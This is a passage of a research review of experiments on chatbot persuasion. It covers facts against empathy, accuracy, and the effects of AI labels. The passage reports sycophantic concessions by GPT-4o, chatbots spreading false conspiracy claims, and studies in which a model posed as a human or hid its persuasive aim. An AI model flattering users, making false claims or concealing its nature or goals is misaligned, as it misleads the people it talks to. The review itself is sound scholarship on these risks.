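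Jiang and colleagues' figures suggest that participants moved towards the chatbot's position, although they describe human opinions as barely shifting. Their description fits the difference between chatting and reading, but the comparison group had also just read a case against its own view, so subtracting that group's change removes much of the persuasive effect. They also counted changes in either direction alike. In the chats without personal information, the average distance between participant and chatbot fell by 1.75 points. The chatbot's movement can account for at most 1.19 of that, so participants must have moved towards it by at least 0.56 points on average, or about 14 percent of the scale. This is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found, although some of the movement is probably regression to the mean.

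The remaining disagreement is about whether a conversation persuades more than a written statement. With about 80 people in each group, Jiang and colleagues could have detected only a large advantage for conversation. The 2025 study of political issues found such an advantage for GPT-4o, but measuring it required far more people.

The chatbot's drift is still a real finding, and it is relevant to empathy. Developers train models partly on what users approve of, and one result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree too readily. One participant called the sale of people's location data dystopian. GPT-4o answered that it understood the concern and that such collection can feel intrusive. The software Jiang and colleagues used to classify replies counted this as a move towards the participant's view. The reply clearly expresses empathy, but it also comes close to conceding the point. A chatbot told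 to be understanding may argue less, which would make it less persuasive even if people like being understood.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used GPT-4o, among other models, so a weakness of that model can't fully explain the drift. They instructed it to supply information, which may have kept it on its side of the argument.

### Seven studies that average to nothing

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled the seven experiments up to May 2025 that compared AI with human persuaders and met their criteria. These included 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. On average, AI and humans were about equally persuasive, with AI ahead by 0.02 SD (interval −0.05 to 0.09). But about three quarters of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average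 is a poor guide to how persuasive any particular chatbot is.

The difference may come from the models and the format. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search ended, and none used a model as capable as those in the 2026 experiments. In seven of the comparisons, people read a single message, so the AI couldn't answer their objections. Topics ranged from vaccination and other health questions to politics, propaganda and a quiz. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) uses these differences to explain why newer studies, with better models in live conversation, find AI more persuasive.

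That is probably right, but the meta-analysis only weakly supports it. Model, format and topic made no significant difference when tested separately. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed all three together, results were 0.49 SD worse for the AI in single messages than in conversations, and 0.22 SD worse on politics than on health. They warn in the published version that an analysis with so many factors and only 12 results may be fitting noise. In the same analysis, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came out more persuasive than GPT-4 with format and topic held constant, which is another reason to be wary of relying on it.

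The handicap experiment offers a better explanation, because the researchers assigned the restriction at random. When an AI can write no more and no faster than a person, it does about as well as a good human persuader. Much of the older evidence that AI and people are equally persuasive comes from similar conditions, such as a single message of under 200 words or, in Salvi's study, one or two sentences at a time. AI's large advantages come from long replies in live conversation.

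### Questions with a right answer

One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), used a quiz and found that AI was clearly more persuasive than people. The experiment involved 1,242 people. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for being right. As they answered, a persuader pushed them towards one of the two answers. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding.

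Participants chose Claude's suggested answer 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. The gap was small when the persuader pushed the correct answer (88.6 to 85.1 percent) and much wider when the persuader pushed a wrong one (45.7 to 35.4 percent). Politeness is a poor explanation for these results, since following bad advice cost people money. Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude's more confident wording made the difference.

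Claude's influence weakened during the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. In nearly all the other experiments, participants met a persuader once per topic and had no chance to learn whether to trust it. Members of a forum meet the same accounts repeatedly, so an AI account that misleads them might also lose its advantage.

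In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied moral questions, where people can't look up the answer. They had 53 people in Hong Kong rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then spoke to a chatbot, which answered in text. For four scenarios, it tried to change their judgement, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. For four others, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated to morality.

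| | Before | After | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Judgements moved in both directions, and the changes were still present two weeks later. Views on how much to punish the offender changed by a smaller amount and less consistently. The shift towards leniency was modest, at half a point on a nine-point scale.

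The design is also vulnerable to regression to the mean. Teng and colleagues chose the direction of the argument from the first rating, so the arguments were always for raising low ratings and lowering high ones, which would tend to happen anyway. The neutral scenarios started near the middle of the scale and would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled the problem out, but with so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain.

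Participants found the persuading chatbot neither more likable nor more convincing than the neutral one. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but the ratings didn't measure whether they noticed. The result does suggest that the chatbot could change people's judgements without being liked any better, although with 53 participants the study could have missed a moderate difference in the ratings.

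### Paid strangers, typing

Participants in these experiments had agreed, usually for money, to stay in a conversation and pay attention, whereas a forum user can scroll past a long reply. For reasons like these, Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that the laboratory results carry over to ordinary life.

The setting also favoured the AI more than a forum would. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. On a forum, people can spend an hour on a comment, link to sources and reuse an argument that worked last week. Since the AI lost its lead when it had to write at a human length and pace, its lead should shrink wherever people have time to write at length. Speech might also help people, because a voice or a face can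 build rapport that text can't. In the video experiment on listening, however, good listening didn't make a story more persuasive.

None of the comparisons between AI and human persuaders deliberately varied empathy or shared identity. The human persuaders were anonymous strangers whom the listener would never meet again. They could claim to come from the listener's town or vote for the same party, but they had no shared history to back this up. If people learn more readily from members of their own group, that advantage had little chance to appear in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that is more persuasive than strangers may not be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts.

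## Experiments that vary what the chatbot says: facts, stories and empathy

Researchers can test which part of a conversation persuades people by giving the same model different instructions and randomly assigning participants to them. Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest experiment of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025. In each conversation, a model received one of eight instructions on how to argue for a policy, such as cutting Britain's carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing became more expensive.

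### Eight ways to argue for a policy

The basic instruction told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. The other seven each added a strategy, and most of these strategies came from research on human persuaders. If Ana told the chatbot that she opposed the hostel because of burglaries, a chatbot with the information instruction would give her crime figures she probably hadn't seen. One using deep canvassing would ask what worried her, repeat her answer in its own words, and hold back its arguments until it understood her view. A storytelling chatbot would describe someone whom a hostel had helped. One using moral reframing would find out which values she cared about and, if fairness was one of them, present the hostel as the fair choice.

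| Instruction | The model's task | Effect relative to the basic instruction (points) | Checkable claims per conversation, final experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine the devices of a skilled advocate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that the listener's community supports the policy | +0.04 | 12.0 |
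| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell a vivid story about someone and invite one in return | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Tie the policy to the listener's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask, listen and validate before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

These effects are averages across all three experiments. The basic instruction moved people by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and storytelling was as persuasive. A chatbot told to use deep canvassing still moved people by almost 7 points. The information instruction moved them by 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the basic instruction.

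Deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction in all four sets of conversations, but the gap varied. In two sets it was about 0.7 points, which could be chance. It was 1.5 points in another set and 3.5 in the final experiment, which used the most capable models.

The norms instruction is also a weak test of shared identity. It told the model to begin by establishing that it and the listener belonged to the same community, but also to cite local support, endorsements and social trends, so it can't isolate the effect of shared identity. The instruction brought no measurable benefit overall, and in the final experiment the norms version did 0.9 points worse than the basic one.

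### How much the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues think information explains most of this pattern. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims tended to persuade more, with a correlation of 0.77. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Across all the study's conditions, including different models and training methods, claim density accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasive effect. Among models that their developers had trained for conversation, it accounted for 75 percent.

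The researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, and an instruction to cite studies may change more than the number of claims. The correlation is also based on only eight strategies, so its 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

In the final experiment, the number of claims did not fully explain how persuasive each version was. The norms, debate and mega versions all made about 12 claims per conversation, but debate and mega were 2.1 and 2.8 points more persuasive than norms. The basic version made only about four claims and was also more persuasive than norms. The subject of a claim evidently matters. Ana may care more about whether burglaries rose near other hostels than about how many of her neighbours support this one.

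The number of claims also poorly predicts the effect of deep canvassing. In the final experiment, deep canvassing made two fewer claims than the basic version. At 0.30 points per claim, its effect should have been 0.6 points smaller, but it was 3.5 points smaller. One possible reason is that conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so a chatbot that spent several turns asking questions had fewer left in which to argue. Another is that a model told to validate people's feelings may also validate their position, as GPT-4o seemed to do when it debated the sale of location data.

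The researchers also trained a reward model, a second AI that predicted how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. For open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points of the gain. Most of the gain probably came from saying better things, which would also help explain how human debaters matched the speed-limited AI with far fewer claims.

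The persuasiveness of the strategies correlated even more strongly with how much people felt they had learned (0.90) than with the number of claims. Learning may be closer to the real mechanism, since a claim that listeners already know or can't follow adds to the count without teaching them anything. But, as with feeling understood, people may have felt they had learned more because they had been persuaded.

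### Conspiracy theories and the case for evidence

The factual approach had worked earlier on believers in conspiracy theories, who were expected to resist it. Many psychologists held that these theories meet a need, such as a need for certainty or for belonging to a group. Costello and colleagues described the prospects for changing believers' minds with facts as grim on this account, because people who want to believe a theory would ignore evidence against it.

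In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested another explanation, that earlier corrections had failed because their evidence was too weak or too general. They recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 Turbo respond to the evidence each person found convincing. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that "evidence matters much more than we thought it did," provided that it relates to what people actually believe.

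A chatbot that answers someone's reasons also pays attention to them, and it may be polite and patient too. *Just the Facts*, the follow-up by Costello and colleagues, tried to separate these ingredients with 1,297 people and eight versions of the dialogue. Belief still fell when participants were told to debate the AI, when the AI kept its explanations short, and when it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The drop disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

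This experiment provides the clearest evidence that facts can be essential. The version without counterevidence could still use rapport, sympathy and appeals to values, but these had no detectable effect. With an average of about 160 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The version that only supplied information provides almost as strong evidence, because it worked without any deliberate attempt at persuasion. The AI's manner may still have mattered, since a chatbot can be courteous while only supplying information.

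Two other findings support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Reasoning was the only type of tactic in the AI's messages that statistically accounted for the change in belief, and participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach. However, the experimenters controlled neither the tactics nor the participants' explanations, and people may prefer to think that evidence persuaded them. Participants who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against their own views, changed their beliefs more.

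A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so facts ought to work well against it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to theories about events that were still developing. Evidence about such events is presumably harder to find than evidence about a theory that investigators have examined for decades.

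### Persuasive claims and accurate claims

Making a chatbot more informative can make it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims in their political conversations using an AI with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were more accurate than not. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the information instruction, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. It also made about three times as many claims, which works out to about ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of two. The accuracy of an older version of GPT-4o fell much less, from 90 to 84 percent.

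The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. The persuasive effect would be about 15.9 points and 30 percent of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16 percent for the average condition.

Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that these chatbots' false claims are a by-product of saying too much, rather than something that helps them persuade. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than under the ordinary information instruction. However, the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. A comparison across all their conditions gives better evidence. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones did not go with more persuasion. One training method, which had models imitate earlier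 successful conversations, raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without changing the persuasive effect.

A stronger test has a chatbot argue for false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The instructions allowed the chatbots to lie in all but one experiment, which required accuracy.

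| Chatbot | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

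Without the accuracy requirement, the same method was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. There was no comparison group, but in earlier experiments with this method, people who chatted about something else barely changed their beliefs. Participants chose theories they were unsure about, so regression to the mean is also unlikely to explain large changes in both directions.

The instruction to be accurate cut the increase in belief by roughly two-thirds and did not measurably weaken the case against the theories. In about 15 percent of conversations, GPT-4o stopped promoting the theory and often ended up arguing against it, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. But even when it kept promoting the theory, it raised belief only 64 percent as much as the standard version did. It made about as many relevant, checkable claims as the standard version, 12.0 per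 conversation compared with 12.6, so it seems to have been less persuasive because there were claims it could no longer make.

This is compatible with the political study. Supporters and opponents of a carbon target both have plenty of true things to say, but someone arguing that the government controls people's behaviour with aircraft trails has few, so a ban on falsehoods hinders them more. Making false claims more often also didn't necessarily raise belief more. Claude made them about half as often as Gemini and raised belief further, although the two models differ in many other ways.

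A chatbot required to be accurate can still mislead people with true statements. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points, and the version with the accuracy instruction raised it by 5.1. Checking each claim separately would not catch a chatbot that truthfully told Ana that three burglaries took place near a hostel last year but left out that similar streets without a hostel had five.

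Unlike the other recent models, GPT-5.2 argued in most conversations against the theory it had been told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. In the first experiment, corrections also lowered belief. After hearing the case for a theory, people talked to another copy of the model that rebutted the false claims, and their belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, since a false claim could embarrass them. If this holds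 on real platforms, a forum's posts would understate how far misleading chatbots had changed its members' beliefs.

### How good the chatbots' empathy was

The main reason for thinking that facts beat empathy is that deep canvassing came last in the political study, but the chatbots were instructed to do only part of what human canvassers do. The instruction focused on open questions, reflective listening and validation, and mentioned anecdotes only as one of several things the model could offer afterwards. When people do deep canvassing, most of the persuasion seems to come from the story. The study mostly tested the listening, so the chatbots' poor result is unsurprising.

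The storytelling instruction came closer to the part of canvassing that works, but it did no better than the basic instruction. It told models to talk about someone they had recently spoken to online, so a model with no such acquaintance had to make one up. A human canvasser can talk about a real relative, and listeners may be able to tell a real story from an invented one.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang and colleagues' experiment in which GPT-4o often made concessions, participants who changed their opinions rated personal stories the most persuasive of the chatbot's strategies. They rated stories persuasive 50 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for logical appeals. In the conspiracy dialogues, by contrast, participants credited the evidence. One possible reason is that topics such as tracking one's children by GPS lend themselves more to personal experience. Neither study's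 ratings show what would have happened without the stories or the evidence.

Other experiments changed the chatbot's manner. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment as *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*. Participants argued either for or against their own view with a chatbot, which either debated them as an opponent or discussed the issue as a collaborator. The researchers measured the difference between participants' feelings toward people who agreed with them and people who disagreed.

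For participants defending their own view, the chatbot's style made no significant difference. The gap in their feelings narrowed by 0.27 SD after a discussion and 0.34 SD after a debate. For those arguing against their own view, the collaborative style worked better by 0.26 SD and also led to more cognitive empathy. A friendlier partner may help most when the task is uncomfortable. That would fit the idea that people need some protection from embarrassment before they reconsider a view, but the experiment did not measure embarrassment.

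In Costello and colleagues' first experiment with GPT-4o, participants rated the chatbot as more collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy theory than when it argued against it (0.83 compared with 0.41 on a scale from −2 to 2). The average change in belief was about the same size in both directions. Participants probably gave the higher rating because they already half believed the theory, so the chatbot was partly agreeing with them. This suggests that people can experience agreement as warmth.

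Fitting an argument to someone's values can also backfire. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that chatbots arguing from political values significantly influenced the attitudes of 336 participants. People with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while some with more extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. This pattern comes from reading transcripts, so it is a hypothesis to test. The overall influence is consistent with the political study, where moral reframing also persuaded people, but less than the basic instruction did.

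### Facts, prejudice and action

Most of these experiments asked people about policies or disputed facts. Deep canvassing was designed to reduce prejudice, where someone's objection may come more from discomfort with a group than from beliefs about it. If Ana's real objection is that she doesn't want homeless people near her, accurate burglary figures won't change that, but a story about one of the hostel's residents might.

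Prejudice often comes with factual claims. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used the factual method on theories that have been central to hatred of Jews for centuries, and belief in them fell. Facts can therefore weaken beliefs deeply rooted in prejudice. Whether feelings about the group also change is a separate question, as it was with the fact-checks of Donald Trump.

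Facts also lose their advantage when the goal is to get people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments used the same kind of instruction to provide information. In the first, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but produced no more signatures. In the second, it increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, the smallest gain of the eight strategies. Combining all the strategies produced the largest gain, at 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how to act (21.2) and asking for small commitments first (20.6).

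This result counts against facts, but it doesn't show that empathy works best. The emotional strategy, which mixed concern for victims with moral outrage, gained somewhere between 16.2 and 20.6 points, no more than practical planning. The strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, although some of them didn't change attitudes at all. When people already support a cause, a direct request may account for most of the effect on signing, whichever strategy the chatbot uses.

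In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked with one of eight charity chatbots, which differed in whether they reasoned emotionally or rationally, sounded optimistic or pessimistic, and spoke with authority or deference. The chatbot's overall personality did not significantly affect donations. People who felt more empathy during the conversation gave more, as did people who found the chatbot trustworthy and competent, but those who felt more empathy may have been more generous to begin with. Pessimistic chatbots put people in a worse mood and seemed less trustworthy, yet people tended to donate slightly more after talking with them. With about 45 people per chatbot, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

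Replies to hate speech that ask the author to consider the target's feelings aim instead to change how the author behaves toward a group.

### What is left after a few weeks

Almost all the comparisons between strategies come from ratings made minutes after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from their first political experiment a month later, the effect of talking with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 in one set of conversations and from 9.0 to 3.8 in another. The effect of only reading a 200-word message started lower, at 6.1 points, but was still 3.0 a month later, so the conversation's advantage had almost disappeared. These figures combine all the strategies, so they can't show whether the effect of a story lasts longer than that of a statistic.

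There is some evidence that stories have a longer-lasting effect than facts. In the first study of a University of Waterloo thesis, only narrative arguments still had an effect after seven weeks. Stories may be easier to remember than figures, particularly when a chatbot has supplied more than twenty figures in nine minutes. But Costello and colleagues' conspiracy dialogues relied on evidence, and they still had an effect after two months. The evidence addressed each person's own reasons for their belief, so even someone who forgot the details might remember that those reasons no longer held up.

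Empathy may also develop after a conversation rather than during it. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people who had argued against their own view with an AI showed no change in their inclination to consider other people's perspectives during the first session, but became slightly more inclined to do so over the next two weeks, by 0.17 SD. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and the comparison group that wrote essays without an AI had only ten people. By the end of the second session, the change since the start was no longer statistically significant.

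## Experiments that vary whether people think they are talking to a machine

Researchers test whether believing that a machine is writing affects persuasion by changing only the source label, which is what they tell participants about the writer. They tell one group that its chat partner is an AI and another that it is a person, while the same model replies to both. Any difference in persuasion then comes from what people believe about the writer, such as that it can't feel anything or belong to their group.

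If Ana is touched by "of course the plan worries you" only because she thinks a neighbour typed it, an AI label should weaken the effect. But the label may also make her think that the writer knows more than a neighbour, has no stake in the hostel, won't judge her and will never change its mind. Some of these beliefs would make the program more persuasive and others less, so an experiment can find no difference because the effects cancel out. The result also depends on which human the researchers invent. They have described the person as an expert, a journalist, a student or a fellow participant, or given only a first name.

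### False beliefs

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, ran conversations like the earlier conspiracy dialogues and told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Of the 955 participants, 506 named a conspiracy theory they believed and 449 named another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers had it use a more human, conversational tone in half of the conditions.

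Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and belief in the other claims fell by 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues ran a Bayesian comparison, which weighs how well two explanations fit the data, and it favoured the explanation without label and tone by about 500,000 to one. The other explanation had six extra terms. If the evidence is spread evenly across them, it is about nine to one against each, which is good but not overwhelming.

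The deception worked on many people. In the "expert" group, 45 percent later described their partner in words that implied a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. The dropout rate was 47.5 percent in the expert group and 42.7 percent in the AI group, but the result also held when the researchers assumed that dropouts had not changed their beliefs.

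A weakness is that the word "expert" implies expertise as well as humanity. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment that separated the two. Everyone talked with GPT-4o for five rounds or five minutes, but the researchers told each person their partner was ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. People became less certain of false beliefs associated with both American parties, and 29 percent switched to the accurate position. The exceptions were two beliefs associated with Republicans, about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

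The expert label increased the change in belief, but the ChatGPT label did not. This suggests that people were responding more to expertise than to the source being human, since a layperson is human too. It also conflicts with Boissin's finding that an expert did no better than an AI. Goel's label specified that the expert was human, while Boissin's did not, which may explain some of the disagreement. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the finding does not mean the source never matters, only that it wasn't what limited persuasion in this setting.

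### When a human label helps

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected that labelling a chatbot as an AI would help it reduce these beliefs, because people would feel less judged by a machine, argue with it less and think it more neutral. The final sample was 554 people who had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. One group debated the theory for three rounds with an AI and was told it was an AI. Another debated the same model but was told it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make these identities believable, the researchers invented backstories, delayed the replies, added spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours. A control group chatted with the AI about the fire service.

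Belief fell by about 13 points when participants were told they were talking to a human and 7 when they were told it was an AI, and barely changed in the control group. How the researchers described the human made no difference. Participants also thought the supposed AI was less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom and self-image, the opposite of what Ballot and colleagues had predicted.

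The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. The roughly 180 who remained in the human-label group may have been unusually trusting, and the researchers did not screen the AI-label group in a similar way. If the 87 had not changed their beliefs at all, the average drop in the full human-label group would have been just under 9 points, close enough to the AI-label group's 7 for chance to explain the difference. If they had changed as much as the AI-label group, the average drop would have been 11. A human label probably did help, but by less than the reported gap.

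Perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the gap, although participants rated it only after the debate. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) gives this explanation some support, reporting that people rated an AI as less persuasive when they had reason to think it was politically biased.

### Arguing less with a machine

On matters of opinion, an AI label can have the opposite effect. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They thought they were talking with either an AI or another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against their initial position. People who thought they were talking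 to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less. They used fewer negations, fewer words like "but" and "however", and fewer statements defending their position. Arguing back makes people harder to persuade because they have to think of more reasons for their own view. For example, if Ana prefers to exercise in the morning and her partner says that evening exercise relieves stress, she might answer, "Yes, but it's easier to get motivated in the morning."

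Tomaino and Jung attribute this to people's beliefs about AI. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. People find it satisfying to change someone's mind, so they have less reason to argue with a partner they think can't be persuaded.

To test the explanation, the researchers varied people's reasons and opportunities to argue. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, participants argued with the AI more and its advantage shrank. The AI also lost its advantage when participants read a message they couldn't answer. These results are more convincing than a correlation between people arguing less and changing their views more, because the researchers controlled what participants knew and could do. Tomaino reports the direction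 of the effects but not their size, so the advantage could be small.

The advantage may not carry over to an openly labelled AI account on a debating forum. People there often want to persuade each other, and those who only read a thread receive its arguments as one-way messages. Tomaino and Jung found that both situations reduced the advantage.

People don't always argue less when they think they are talking to a machine. Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people used words that connect arguments, although those who thought they were talking to an AI used a narrower vocabulary. Ballot and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels in how much participants said they had looked for flaws and thought of objections. Results may vary between studies because the human in the comparison varies. People may enjoy trying to change a fellow participant's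 mind about exercise, but see less chance of changing an expert's mind about a conspiracy.

### What the label tells people

An AI label can only matter if it changes whether people believe they are talking to a machine. Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Just before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a prominent AI label with 1,500 British adults. A chatbot argued for one of 60 policies, which the researchers had chosen because earlier conversations about them had been persuasive.

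| What participants saw | Rise in support for the policy (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label also barely changed people's warmth toward the chatbot. But 98 to 99 percent of people in every group, including those who saw no label, recognized that they were talking to an AI. The experiment therefore shows that a reminder has little or no effect, but not what would happen if people believed they were talking to a human.

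Revealing the chatbot's aim reduced persuasion much more. People who saw its instructions said they argued against it more in their heads, rated it 5 points colder out of 100 and changed their views about half as much. So people resist a machine when they know what it is trying to do, although this group rated their resistance only after giving their final opinion. The notice also quoted an instruction to hide the persuasive goal, which may have made the chatbot look dishonest. That could help explain why the earlier conspiracy dialogues still persuaded people when Costello and colleagues simply told them that the AI would try to change their minds.

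### Donations and the bot called Jessie

In an older experiment, many people ignored a label identifying the chatbot as a bot. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a chatbot asked 790 people to donate part of their $2 payment to Save the Children. The program combined fixed questions with replies that people had written in earlier conversations. The name before each message was "Jessie" for half of the participants and "Jessie (bot)" for the other half. The chatbot also asked some participants personal questions, such as whether they had children.

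Among those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36 percent still thought they were talking to a human, compared with 34 percent of those who saw only "Jessie". The label barely affected what people believed, so it is unsurprising that the label alone had no clear effect on donations. But people who thought Jessie was human had about 55 percent higher odds of donating. Personal questions about people's lives seemed to increase donations only in this group.

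The researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs, so the beliefs may not have caused the donations. Jessie sometimes misunderstood people, and one participant concluded that it was a bot because it wouldn't accept an answer and kept asking. A conversation like that would make someone more likely to suspect a bot and less likely to donate, even if the suspicion itself had no effect. Shi and colleagues also compared only the people who believed the label they saw, and those who saw the bot label donated less often. But this comparison isn't randomized either, because it keeps about two-thirds of one group and one-third of the other.

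Even so, two findings matter for covert accounts. People who saw the plain name "Jessie" but suspected a bot were the least likely to donate. Suspected deception may therefore make a chatbot less persuasive than honest disclosure does, although poor replies could also explain this result. Among people who believed the label, those who thought they were talking to a human were more likely to donate a different amount than they had promised in the chat. Shi and colleagues suggest that people felt pressure to look generous in front of another person. If so, people may also say they agree with an apparently human account when they don't.

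Clumsy replies are less of an obstacle for chatbots now. In the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI raised average donations by 21 pence out of a possible £1, while the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. The experiment used no labels, so it can't show how much an AI label would have reduced donations, but it shows that a chatbot can raise money without the awkward replies that revealed Jessie was a bot.

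### Feeling heard by a machine

A label has a more consistent effect on how people rate empathy. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) independently varied who wrote a supportive reply and who the reader thought had written it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people in this study generally found the AI's replies more supportive and responsive than the human ones, but felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. With accurate labels, AI and human replies made people feel equally heard, because the AI's better wording roughly offset the effect of its label.

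*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes another experiment in which an AI wrote every reply. People rated the replies as more empathetic when the label named a human author, but the advantage was smaller among people who suspected that the human had used AI to edit the reply. The paper's title also indicates that people chose to receive empathy from humans even though they rated AI's empathy higher.

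The same loss appears when the message gives advice rather than comfort. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) compared identical advice under different labels. People rated advice labeled as an AI's 0.27 SD less empathic and 0.28 SD less reliable than advice labeled as a human's, but just as easy to understand. Advice labeled as coming from a human working with an AI did no better than advice labeled as coming from an AI alone.

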